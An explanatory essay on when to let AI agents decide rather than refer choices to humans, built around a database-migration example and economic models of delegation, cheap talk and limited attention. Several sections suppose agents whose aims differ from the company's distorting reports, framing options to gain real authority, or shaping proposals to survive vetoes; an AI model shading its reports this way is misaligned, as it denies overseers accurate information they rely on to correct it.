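# Local knowledge as a reason to delegate decisions to AI agents

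## The question, and Hayek's argument about local knowledge

Delegation means letting one party make decisions on behalf of another. The principal is the person or organisation being acted for, such as a shop owner, a general or a company. The agent acts for the principal, and holds the decision rights over any question it may settle without asking. For most of the history of the subject, both parties were people. Now many agents are AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Whoever uses an AI agent must choose how much it may decide alone. Full referral is one end of the range, where the agent passes every decision back to a human along with all the relevant information.

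Armies have written doctrine on this choice, called mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an order and leaves the means to the subordinate. The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The manual traces the practice to Prussia, where reformers noticed after Napoleon's victory at Jena that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. In their method, *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), a commander set a goal, a time limit and the resources. The subordinate worked out the rest, and could go against earlier orders if the situation in front of him called for it.

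### Fog and friction

The usual reason for commanding this way is that war makes communication unreliable. In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz used the word friction for the countless small accidents that make simple things difficult in war. For example, fog keeps a report from reaching the general, and rain turns a battalion's three-hour march into eight hours. Clausewitz also judged that much of the information in war is contradictory, more of it false and most of it doubtful, and that frightened men make it worse by exaggerating bad news.

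A general who tries to decide everything under these conditions will decide late and from wrong facts, and some of his orders will go wrong anyway. He does better to state the purpose and trust the person on the ground with the rest. The U.S. Army quotes its own 1905 regulation, under which officers should avoid detailed instructions when the situation may change before an order arrives.

Much of this problem goes away when a data link replaces the courier. An AI agent working on a company's servers can ask its human a question in under a second, and both the question and the answer arrive intact. Yet some writing about AI borrows from mission command and still treats poor communication as a reason to delegate. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, urges the US Department of Defense to place AI agents under commanders who give them intent. The model Nichols offers is a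 hobbyist's set of agents, run from a basement in Maryland, that search for underpriced AI hardware. They work around the clock within their commander's intent, "even when he is unreachable", and Nichols wants commanders to build trust by watching how agents perform when cut off. That is a fair test for a drone whose signal the enemy is jamming, but the hobbyist can presumably be reached by phone most of the time he is awake.

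Good communication links solve fewer problems than they seem to, because they carry false reports as fast as true ones. Whether armies with good links delegate less is a historical question. Still, if the argument for discretion is that messages get lost, it gives little reason to grant discretion to an AI agent whose messages reliably get through.

### Four reasons to delegate

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to move its customer database to a new system, copying every record and keeping the website running. After reading 400 files of code, configuration and old notes, the agent faces a choice that nobody foresaw. The new database accepts only one record per email address, but the old one has two or more records for several thousand addresses. The agent has learned from the files that an old billing script creates a second record on purpose when a customer signs a second contract,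 while a support form creates one by accident when somebody presses a button twice. The agent could merge the duplicates, keep them all and change the rule, or stop and ask.

Four quite different reasons might lead the company to let the agent settle this alone:

- Bad links: the agent's question cannot reach a human, or the reply comes back too late or garbled.
- Too little time: the link works, but the website is failing and no human could answer fast enough.
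- Greater skill: the agent knows more about databases in general than the human does.
- Local knowledge: the agent has read these particular files and the human has not.

Writers on delegation tend to treat these reasons as one. Within a few lines, the U.S. Army says that no one person knows enough to make every important decision in combat or could keep up with the number of them, and that subordinates often see better what is happening and can seize chances that soon pass. All of that may be true, but a change in circumstances can weaken one reason without weakening the others. Circumstances have changed for AI agents, so it helps to set the reasons aside one at a time.

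Suppose the company can send its human engineer every file the agent has opened, instantly and for free, so that poor communication links are not the obstacle. Suppose also that the move can wait until Monday and that the engineer is as good with databases as the agent. The engineer still has 400 files to read. Skimming them at two minutes each would take more than thirteen hours, and skimming is probably not enough, because the billing script matters only to a reader who connects it with a rule in another file.

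For a principal to use local knowledge, someone must transmit it, and the principal must then absorb it, which takes time and attention to read, understand and weigh. Assuming that files can be sent for free removes only the burden of transmission. Local knowledge gives a separate reason to delegate only to the extent that absorption still takes substantial time and attention.

Instead of forwarding 400 files, the agent could write two sentences reporting that several thousand addresses have duplicate records, that some look deliberate, and asking whether to merge them. The engineer could answer in half a minute, and quite often that is the right thing to do. But the two sentences already depend on the agent's judgement about which facts matter and what counts as looking deliberate, and the engineer cannot check that judgement without opening the files. The engineer takes the last step of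 the decision, but the agent has already taken most of the others. How much the engineer loses that way depends on how well the facts can be summarized, which the economist Friedrich Hayek discussed in 1945.

### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against the view that a central board could run an economy efficiently by calculating the best use of resources from known techniques and people's wants. He granted that this would be a matter of pure logic if someone had all the data, but argued that no one ever does. Knowledge of the relevant circumstances is scattered among many people in fragments that are incomplete and often contradictory. Some planning has to happen either way, so the dispute is over who does it. For Hayek, the answer depended on whether it is easier to give one authority all the dispersed knowledge or to give individuals the extra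 knowledge they need to fit their plans together.

That depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, the knowledge of general rules, which corresponds to skill in the database case. He contrasted it with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which economists now usually shorten to local knowledge. For example, somebody knows of a machine that stands idle part of the day, or of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a shipper makes a living from steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Nearly everyone has some such advantage over everyone else. Hayek wrote that others can benefit from it only if they leave the decisions that depend on it to the person who has it, or make them with that person's active cooperation. Active cooperation could mean that an agent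 informs and a principal decides.

Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change. If they didn't, a board could collect the facts once and plan for years. He thought economists had lost sight of this by looking at aggregates, which are far steadier than the individual changes they summarize. For example, one supplier may fail to deliver and another step in the same day, or a factory may turn out to need roof tiles that no production plan had listed.

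Hayek's next point, about statistics, bears most directly on the agent's two-sentence question. A central authority cannot take in every circumstance, so it works from totals. These lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, any of which may decide the case at hand. "Several thousand duplicate addresses" is such a statistic, because it counts second contracts together with accidental duplicates. Hayek concluded that a central planner will have to find some way of leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot". Henderson (2024) applies the idea to daily work in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, "The Use of Knowledge in Society"*, asking students to imagine needing a planner's permission each time they wanted to act on something they knew about their own job.

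Hayek based all this on common business experience and offered no measurements. He gave reasons to expect that a centre loses something when it decides from summaries, but he didn't provide a way to tell how large the loss is in a given case.

### What the man on the spot does not know

Half of Hayek's argument is about the limits of local knowledge. After concluding that the man on the spot should decide, he immediately added that this man "cannot decide solely on the basis of his limited but intimate knowledge", because almost anything that happens in the world might affect the choice he ought to make. A decision that fits its immediate surroundings perfectly can still be wrong for the wider economy, so somebody has to tell him enough about that economy to avoid such mistakes.

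Hayek's solution was the price system. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin. Its users need to know only that tin has become scarcer relative to other things, and they learn this from its higher price. They use less tin, makers of substitutes adjust, and the effect spreads to people who never hear of the original cause. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

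Hayek's tin example gives reasons both for and against delegation. It shows that a single number can replace a great many details without harm, provided the person who receives it needs nothing else. When an agent can summarize its findings that well, it can easily refer the decision upward, and local knowledge is a weak reason to let it decide. But the example also depends on prices, and an agent inside a company has no equivalent. The coding agent can't look up a price to learn how much the finance department cares about old customer records. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) makes a related point about the ethics of software. Developers know the edge cases, the silent failures and how long data persists, while managers know who will use the product and under what rules. A sound decision usually needs both kinds of knowledge, and nothing comparable to a price system brings them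 together.

Military doctrine includes the same concession. The U.S. Army tells commanders to consider tighter control when several units must coordinate closely, as in an air assault or a river crossing under fire, and to relax it for a pursuit, where units can act more independently. A company officer may know the near bank better than anyone else and still ruin the crossing by moving too early. The coding agent would face a similar problem if another team were rewriting the billing system in the same week.

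Clausewitz adds another reason to doubt the person on the scene, who learns facts by being there but also gives some of them too much weight. He wrote that sense impressions are stronger than ideas reached by calm reflection, so even a commander who made the plan himself will often think it mistaken once he sees the field. He advised commanders to hold to the plan.

### Three meanings of "cannot be centralised"

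The claim that local knowledge cannot reach the centre covers three separate claims, and free, instant messages do different things to each.

It may mean that the holder cannot put the knowledge into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that he could ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance. He explained that people know some things only by relying on them while they attend to something else. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words. As Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". Gogoll, among others, includes tacitness when summarizing Hayek, but Hayek's own examples in 1945 mostly do not need it, since a shipper can tell anyone in one sentence that a steamer is leaving half empty. The claim is also weak for the coding agent, because what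 the agent has seen is already text that anyone can copy. It may still be partly true, since a reader of 400 files could judge from naming habits and scraps of old comments that a record is deliberate, and be unable to list all those clues afterwards.

Or it may mean that the knowledge is out of date when it arrives. Hayek relied heavily on this point, stressing prompt use and the "fleeting moment". An instant link delivers a message without delay, but the message can go out of date before a human reads it. Customers go on creating records all weekend while the agent's question waits for Monday. So this claim still holds to the extent that humans are slow to read, which makes it partly a claim about absorption.

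The remaining possibility is that there is too much information for one mind to process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), which argues that AI will undo much of Hayek's case, treats this limit as separate from knowledge that its holder cannot hand over. Making information easier to send does not remove the limit, and may make the overload worse by removing the reason to send less. Of the three claims, this one provides most of the case for delegating to an agent whose files anyone could forward.

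### Means and ends

Hayek's examples of the man on the spot, such as the shipper and the estate agent, act on their own account. He described the problem as one of using resources well for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", so the people who have the local facts are also pursuing their own ends. An AI agent with local facts is pursuing its principal's ends. The principal also has private knowledge about what the work is for, and the agent may have no file that records it.

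So local knowledge of circumstances is a much better reason to give discretion over means than over ends. Under the 1905 regulation that the U.S. Army quotes, an order should likewise stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed". The coding agent is well placed to choose what order to copy the tables in, how to test the copy, and how to sort deliberate duplicates from accidental ones. But the company should decide whether a person with two contracts counts as one customer or two.

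The person on the spot can find it hard to tell which decisions also concern others. Gogoll describes a developer who knows that a cache keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer sees this as an ordinary engineering trade-off and so never raises it, though for the company it may be a question of users' privacy.

Something similar could be true of the duplicates. Suppose the finance department has promised its auditors to leave every customer record untouched until the end of the year. The engineer could have passed that on in one line, with almost no effort to write or read it, but didn't because nobody at the company knew that the new database would force a choice about duplicates.

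## Delegation models: better information against different aims

The finance department's promise to the auditors fits in one line, but nobody sent it to the agent. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, explained why such facts so often go unsent. After a bad decision, people can usually find one easily shared fact that would have prevented it. But to send that fact in time, somebody would have had to know beforehand that it would matter. Otherwise, they could send it only as part of a much larger body of knowledge, most of which the recipient would never use. The benefit should therefore be compared with the effort of transferring that whole body of knowledge.

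Jensen and Meckling called knowledge specific when it costs a lot to transfer between people, like the quirks of a particular machine, and general when it costs little, like prices and quantities. They counted knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook does not transfer the physics in it. Their transfer cost therefore includes the cost of learning the knowledge as well as the cost of sending it.

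An organisation can bring knowledge and decision rights together by moving the knowledge to whoever decides or moving the decision to whoever knows. In a market, this happens without a planner, because someone who knows how to fill a half-empty steamer can buy the space and gain or lose by the choice. Employees can't sell a decision right and keep the money, so management has to assign the rights and check how people use them. Jensen and Meckling complained that Hayek had simply presumed that markets do both.

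They pictured the choice as two costs that change as a decision moves down the hierarchy. Mistakes from poor information become rarer, at least until the decision reaches the people who know most about it, while mistakes from conflicting objectives become more common. The best place for the decision is where moving it one more step down would raise the cost of conflicting objectives by as much as it lowers the cost of poor information. Even there, the organisation will make some bad decisions of both kinds.

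On this account, better information technology can lead a company either to centralize decisions or to delegate them. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used it to collect detailed, timely reports from its shops and direct them hour by hour from headquarters. J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who then chose their own stock. The company with the customer database can likewise centralize by sending the engineer a digest of the 400 files, or delegate by giving the agent access to what finance has promised.

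### Formal and real authority

Jensen and Meckling sketched their two curves without deriving them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model in which information determines who is in control. A principal and an agent can choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates, and some of them are very bad. Each party decides how hard to investigate and learns either everything or nothing. A principal who has learned nothing will approve whatever an informed agent proposes, because overruling it means picking at random. The principal then has formal authority, the right to decide, while the agent has real authority, effective control over the decision.

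In the model, a formal right to overrule can also have little effect. Suppose the engineer examines one in ten of the coding agent's choices closely enough to form a view, the agent is informed on nine in ten, and the two would agree on eight in ten. The right changes the outcome only when both are informed and disagree, which is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.8% of choices. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the idea to commercial AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though a manager signs off.

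In Aghion and Tirole's account, a principal gives up the formal right, despite the small downside of keeping it, mainly to motivate the agent. People who expect the boss to overrule them put less work into finding things out. They also find a job more attractive when they have more say in it, so the principal can pay them less. Neither reason applies well to an AI agent, which draws no wage and is unlikely to open fewer files because the engineer rejected its last proposal. The case for delegating to an AI agent therefore has to rest mostly on what the agent knows.

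Some of the advice from delegation models still applies after the change. The models predict that principals will keep the decisions they already know a lot about. They also describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without asking and the principal reviews the result later, reversing it only if the harm exceeds the cost of reversal. Keeping the old database for a month would make that cost low, so the company could let the agent decide about the duplicates and still correct its mistakes.

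### What an uncheckable report is worth

In Aghion and Tirole's model, each party learns everything or nothing. Economists use a simpler problem to study how a summary loses information. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. In the database case, it could be the share of the spare budget that should be spent on checking the copied records, which depends on how messy the files are. The agent knows the number because it has read the files, but the engineer hasn't read them.

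Given the same facts, the agent's preferred number is the company's plus b, where b is the difference between their aims. At b = 0.1, the agent would always spend ten points more on checks than the company would want. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wanted.

If the engineer decides without the local information, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the engineer delegates, the agent picks the option it prefers, which is always off by b, so the company loses b². At b = 0.1, that loss is 0.010.

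The engineer could also ask the agent for the number and then decide. If the engineer believed every report, an agent that knew the right share to be 0.5 would say 0.6. An engineer who realised this would subtract 0.1, the agent would then add more, and the engineer would soon learn nothing from exact reports. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium the agent in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the right share. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, corrected mistakes in the original proof without changing the theorem.

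At b = 0.1, there are two intervals. The agent says "low" if the right share is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the engineer picks the midpoint of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. The agent has no reason to lie. If the right share is exactly 0.3, the agent would like 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the two words. It prefers "low" when the share is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

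*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), derives the rule that each interval must be 4b longer than the one before it. At b = 0.1, three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, which doesn't fit between 0 and 1. The greatest possible number of intervals, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1, and the company's loss is then 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. This loss is the best case for reporting, since there is always another equilibrium in which the engineer ignores the agent.

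| Difference of aims, b | Decide blind | Ask for a report | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegating beats asking the agent for a report whenever the report is informative and b, the difference in aims, is above zero. With two intervals, for example, asking gives the company an expected loss of b² + 1/48, compared with b² from delegating. From b = 0.25 upward, no informative report is possible, but up to about 0.289 the company still does better to let the agent decide than to decide without information. An agent that decides has nobody to mislead, so it uses everything it knows, and the company loses only from the difference in aims.

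*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to ask the agent for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The limit of 0.289 in the example is the standard deviation of the right action, which is roughly how far off a blind guess typically is. If the engineer already knew that the right share lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the limit would drop to 0.058, and an agent with b = 0.1 should no longer decide. The case for delegation therefore depends on how much the agent knows that the engineer does not, and an agent may read many files without learning much that the engineer could not have guessed.

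### Vetoes, limits and what the agent chooses to learn

Many companies would want a compromise where the agent proposes and a human can refuse. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A plausible reason is that an agent that expects refusals will propose whatever is likely to pass, so its proposals follow the facts less closely. A permission prompt, which asks a human to approve one action, is a veto of this kind. The result applies to AI agents only if they adjust their proposals in this way. If they don't, a veto would not leave the principal worse off.

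In the example, delegation works better with a limit set in advance. Economists have long studied rules that restrict which actions an agent may choose, and *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) builds on that work. Suppose the engineer lets the agent spend any share of the budget up to 0.9. At b = 0.1, the limit matters only when the right share is above 0.8, because only then would the agent otherwise spend more than 0.9. The company's loss falls from 0.010 to 0.0087. With the best limit for each b, which is 1 − b, delegation beats deciding blind until b reaches 0.5, compared with 0.289 when there is no limit. The engineer can set the limit without reading anything, but has to know whether the agent tends to spend too much or too little.

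Deimen and Szalay (2017) object that the agent may choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision finds out what is best for himself, while one who must give advice may look for facts that are useful to both him and the principal, because he knows the principal will discount self-serving information. The paper describes conditions under which asking for advice then beats delegating. By this reasoning, a coding agent that had to justify a merge to the engineer would read the contract files, while one with a free hand would read only what it needs to make the copy run. Whether AI agents react this way is an empirical question, but an engineer can get some of the benefit by telling the agent which files to read.

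### The perfectly aligned agent

When b is zero, the agent has no reason to distort its report. It can give the exact number and the engineer can act on it, so asking and delegating both lead to zero loss. In the rest of the table, delegation does better in every row but the last. For small b, the loss is about b/3 from asking and b² from delegating, and both approach zero as the aims converge. In this model, delegation has an advantage over asking only because the principal can't trust the report, so there is no reason to delegate when the agent is perfectly aligned and communication is free.

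The tie also assumes that the agent weighs its facts as well as the principal would. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give an example in which it does not. A forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% when rain is certain and at 40% when dry weather is certain. A principal who has no forecast of her own, but knows that he is underconfident, benefits from letting him place her bets on rain. She would do even better if she could hear the forecast before betting, because she would know that 60% means rain and could take bets that he would refuse. The agent has the same aims as the principal and better information, but a free report still beats delegation.

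Hayek's argument requires that even a truthful report take the principal some effort to use, and this model leaves that effort out. Without it, delegating to a perfectly aligned agent that judges well is only as good as deciding from the agent's report. With any such effort, delegating is better.

### When the principal can read the logs

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the agent can say anything, and nobody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one in which information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but cannot lie. An AI agent seems closer to the verifiable case, because its logs can record which files it opened and which commands it ran, and the engineer can open the same files.

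If the engineer knows that the agent has the facts and can prove them, withholding them doesn't work well either. An agent that wants a bigger checking budget will show that the files are a mess, so the engineer will take silence as a sign that they are fairly clean. An agent with moderately messy files then does better to prove their condition too, and so on, until only the agent with the cleanest files gains nothing from proof. The engineer therefore learns the truth and makes the right decision.

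The table's result reverses if checking takes no effort, because asking then causes no loss at any b, while delegating still causes a loss of b². Readable logs that took no effort to check would therefore make asking better than delegating whenever the aims differ at all, and equal to it when they don't. So for an AI agent, Dessein's argument for delegation weakens, as does the older argument based on poor communication links.

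But a log of 400 files takes time to check. Aghion and Tirole call information hard only if the other party can verify it immediately and without effort, and by that test the log is hard information only for someone who has already read it. An engineer who reads the two-sentence question and skips the log is again relying on an unverified report, though a spot check could expose an error in it. The log also doesn't show how the agent weighed what it read, so the agent's statement that it is 95% sure a record is deliberate is as uncheckable as the word "high". Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, separates such statements from trust when setting how much weight to give an AI's recommendation, and relies mainly on outside evidence of reliability.

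The interval result also assumes an agent that works out how the principal will read its reports and adjusts them accordingly. If an AI agent doesn't do that, and its bias always has the same direction and size, the engineer can ask for its number and subtract b. Espitia shows why the bias may not be constant. In one of his examples, a manager agrees with the chief executive about bonuses but is reluctant to fire anyone, so the conflict grows when the news is bad. An AI agent might similarly share the company's view on routine copying but not on deletions. The engineer would then need to know the facts to know how much to subtract.

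### Deferring to an AI whose aims are uncertain

The classic models assume that the principal knows b. Herrmann and colleagues regard this as unrealistic for AI systems, and uncertainty about b increases the expected loss from delegating. In the worked example, that loss is the average of b². An agent that is equally likely to want 0.3 too much or 0.3 too little is unbiased on average, but delegating to it gives the company an expected loss of 0.09, which is worse than deciding without the agent's information.

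The principal may not be free to fix b either. Park calls the use of commercial AI "stacked delegation", because the company delegates to a system whose values its vendor has set. Park gave language models two-option business scenarios and checked whether they would change their recommendation when the context gave them a legitimate reason to. An open-weight model was much less able to do so after its developer's alignment training. The leading commercial models were at least as rigid, though Park could not compare them before and after training. The company's prompts can change recommendations only within the range the vendor allows.

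Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should prefer an agent's choice to her own. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it every time earns her 2 on average. Bob can look into another box and so rule out one of the three values. If Bob shared her aims, letting him decide would earn her about 2.33. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she can't tell which. Delegating to him earns her only about 1.92, because his different aims lower her average by 0.42, more than the 0.33 his extra knowledge adds. She should therefore decide for herself.

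They also credit Dorst and colleagues with a result on how much trust it takes to delegate everything. When a principal and an agent have the same aims, the principal will want to hand over every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that, for any quantity, if she learned that the agent expected it to be at least some amount, she would expect at least that amount too.

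Reading more than the principal does not guarantee this. If the engineer learned that the agent expected no harm from merging the accidental duplicates, the engineer might well stop worrying about a technical fault but still worry about the auditors, because the agent has never seen finance's promise. One such gap in the agent's knowledge is enough to rule out delegating everything, even if the agent has exactly the right aims.

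When aims may differ too, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition for delegation, which they call near-perfect alignment. After learning what the agent believes and values, the principal must rank all the available options as the agent does. They assume both parties are ideal maximisers of expected utility, which neural networks may not be, and they expect the problem to be harder with less transparent systems.

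Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The principal only needs to expect the agent's choices to cause fewer or smaller losses than her own, over the problems likely to come up. On that basis the company could let the agent decide how to make the move, but decide for itself whose records may change. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could find out by trial and error where an agent does better, but note that this works less well as the stakes rise. A company can try an agent on many small tables and compare results, but it will probably move its main customer database only once.

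## How much one decision-maker can take in

The delegation models leave out the time a principal needs to take in a report, which is more than thirteen hours for the engineer with the 400 files. When that time is included, the principal has to weigh it against the loss from delegating.

The following rule of thumb is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published paper. Let c be the principal's loss from absorbing a full and truthful report, and let b² be the expected loss from letting the agent decide, as in the example of the checking budget. The principal should ask for the report only if c is smaller than b².

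Suppose a loss of 1 in that example is worth $100,000 to the company, and the engineer's time costs $100 an hour. Skimming the files takes about thirteen hours and costs about $1,330. If b is 0.1, delegating costs $1,000, so the agent should decide. If b is 0.2, delegating costs $4,000, so the engineer should read the files. The two costs are equal when b is about 0.115. Higher stakes favour reading. If the same mistakes cost ten times as much, delegating at b = 0.1 would cost $10,000, and the engineer should read the files in that case too.

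The rule assumes that the agent has every relevant fact, but the coding agent doesn't know about the finance department's promise to the auditors. The real loss from delegating is therefore b² plus the loss caused by that ignorance. The company also has to compare c with b² before anybody has read the files, so both numbers are guesses. Economists do know a good deal about what makes c large.

### Why free messages do not make information cheap

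Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world that information uses up attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to rabbits, which make lettuce scarce as they multiply. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reproduces the passage.

Simon added that most of the burden of information falls on whoever receives it, a remark that Hapgood's *Designing organizations for an information rich world* (2018) also highlights. A faster link makes information easier to send but doesn't reduce the work of reading it. Hapgood also quotes the economist Martin Shubik, who observed that the best system for protecting an ordinary shareholder does not send him the full, detailed finances. He would have no time to read them, so sending them would give him little real protection.

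Some economists concluded that easier access to information should lead firms to delegate more decisions. *Information Technology and the 'New Managerial Work'*, an MIT working paper from 1991, models a firm in which computers automate routine tasks and produce more valuable information than top managers can handle. The firm responds by delegating more and paying people for performance. This is a theoretical prediction, but it shows that better communication can strengthen the case for delegation when the limit is how much a decision-maker can take in.

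Simon's argument also means that the engineer's wage understates c. If six agents depend on the same engineer, the other five may be waiting while the engineer reads one agent's files. c is therefore the value of the work the engineer would otherwise have done, and it rises with the number of agents.

### The delay and labour of reading

A firm with too much to read can hire more readers. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors with limited capacity and asked how many of them it takes to produce an answer within a given delay. Each manager needs one unit of time to read one item, whether the item is raw data or a colleague's report. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare three ways of processing four items under these rules:

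| Arrangement | Time until the answer | Total work | Time before the next batch can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two managers read two items each, then one reads the other's report | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two managers read two items each, then a third reads both reports | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Splitting the work always adds labour, because somebody has to read the reports, but it lets the firm either reach an answer sooner or handle a faster flow of tasks. Radner looked for the quickest answer and found that the efficient hierarchies are lopsided. Even the top manager reads some raw data, because otherwise they would sit idle until the reports came in. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, studied how to handle a faster flow. In their model, communication takes time because people have to absorb what others send, and individuals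 hand tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded.

Under Radner's rules, eight engineers could get through the 400 files in 53 units of time. Each would read 50 files, and they would combine their findings in three rounds of reports. At two minutes a unit, they would finish in an hour and three-quarters instead of thirteen hours, for less than 2% more work. On this evidence, a company with enough engineers could often manage full referral.

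Garicano and Prat point out that this line of research starts from operations such as adding numbers or finding the largest, which people can divide among themselves without losing anything. Eight people can each add up 50 of 400 numbers, and their subtotals will add up to the right total. Dividing up the files on the customer database does lose information. If one engineer reads the billing script and another reads the rule that gives it meaning, neither has any reason to mention what they saw, and the duplicates look accidental in all eight reports.

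Delay matters even when communication is perfect. In *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, Van Zandt (1994) studied a company that divides a resource among its shops while their needs keep changing. He assumed that everyone doing the calculations shares one memory, so passing information between them takes no time or effort. He chose this assumption to make clear that any benefit from decentralization came from the time it takes to compute.

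The central office in his model needs 4 + log₂n periods to work out an allocation for n shops. With 64 shops, it acts on data that are ten periods old. If the company forms eight divisions of eight shops, each division office needs only seven periods. If the correlation between a shop's needs in one period and the next is 0.9, it falls to 0.48 after seven periods and 0.35 after ten, so the division offices have noticeably better information. But the company does 225 calculations a period instead of 193, and the centre divides the resource among the divisions using data that are fourteen periods old.

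In Van Zandt's model, all offices calculate at the same speed. A human centre reads far more slowly than the AI agents that report to it, so its information should be even more out of date than in the model.

### Passing up only the exceptions

Organisations have long dealt with scarce attention by sending only unusual problems to the top. Alfred Sloan, then running General Motors, said in 1924 that routine details never reached the senior managers: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2024). Luis Garicano turned this practice into an economic model in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) adds AI to his model.

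Workers in Garicano's model meet problems of varying difficulty. They solve the ones they can and take the rest to a more knowledgeable solver, whose time is limited. Suppose workers meet one problem an hour each and can solve 80% of them, and each request takes six minutes of the solver's time. Fifty workers then produce ten requests an hour, which is all one solver can handle. If the workers could solve 90%, the solver could support a hundred.

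The model separates two improvements that people often lump together as information technology. When communication becomes easier, workers learn less and send more questions up the hierarchy, whereas when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, they learn more and settle more problems themselves.

Suppose a problem comes up four times a month. Each request for help takes 30 minutes of the solver's time, while learning to handle the problem takes the worker 90 minutes of study a month. Learning is better, because asking would take 120 minutes a month. If a new messaging system cuts each request to 15 minutes, asking takes only 60 minutes a month, and the worker should stop studying and refer the problem upward. If the company then writes a searchable manual that cuts the study time to 40 minutes, the worker should go back to handling the problem without help.

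So an instant link between an AI agent and its principal is, on its own, a reason for more referral. But the drawback of asking in this model is the time the solver spends helping, and a faster link removes only the part spent sending and waiting. The engineer's thirteen hours would remain. Giving the agent a search tool over the company's old emails and policies is a reason for less referral, because the agent can then answer some of its own questions. A search might have turned up the promise to the auditors.

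Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time, so human time limits what people and AI can do together. In their model, AI agents that know about as much as ordinary workers draw the most knowledgeable people into supporting them, and firms become smaller and less decentralized. AI agents that know as much as the people who used to solve workers' hard problems have the reverse effect, because workers can take those problems to the AI. The model covers general knowledge, so every AI agent knows the same things and nobody gains by having read particular files.

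That difference affects which questions an AI agent should refer. In Garicano's model, workers ask upward because the person above knows more about the problem. Here, the engineer knows less than the coding agent about why the duplicates exist, but more about what the company wants done with its customer records. The engineer can therefore answer a question about the company's wishes in a line, but would have to read the billing script to answer a question about it.

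### Four ways for full referral to fail

Full referral can fail over a perfect link for four reasons:

- Volume: more material arrives than the principal has time to read.
- A short decision window: the chance to decide passes before a human can respond.
- Knowledge that resists words: the principal has everything the agent can write down and still lacks part of what the agent used.
- Interdependence: nobody can judge one choice without learning about all the others.

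A growing volume of questions causes delays well before it exceeds the reviewer's capacity. If a reviewer can answer 60 questions an hour on average, and questions arrive at random and vary in how long they take, the standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from question to answer as 1/(60 − λ) hours, where λ is the number of questions arriving per hour.

| Questions per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer |
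|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

Going from 50 questions an hour to 58 adds 16% to the reviewer's work and makes the average wait five times as long. A reviewer can't use idle time to answer questions that haven't arrived yet, and a nearly full schedule leaves little time to work off a backlog. If every question took exactly one minute, rather than averaging one minute, the waits would be shorter, at about 3.5 minutes for 50 an hour and 15.5 for 58, but they would still grow without limit at 60. At 70 an hour, the backlog grows by ten questions every hour, leaving 80 unanswered after an eight-hour day.

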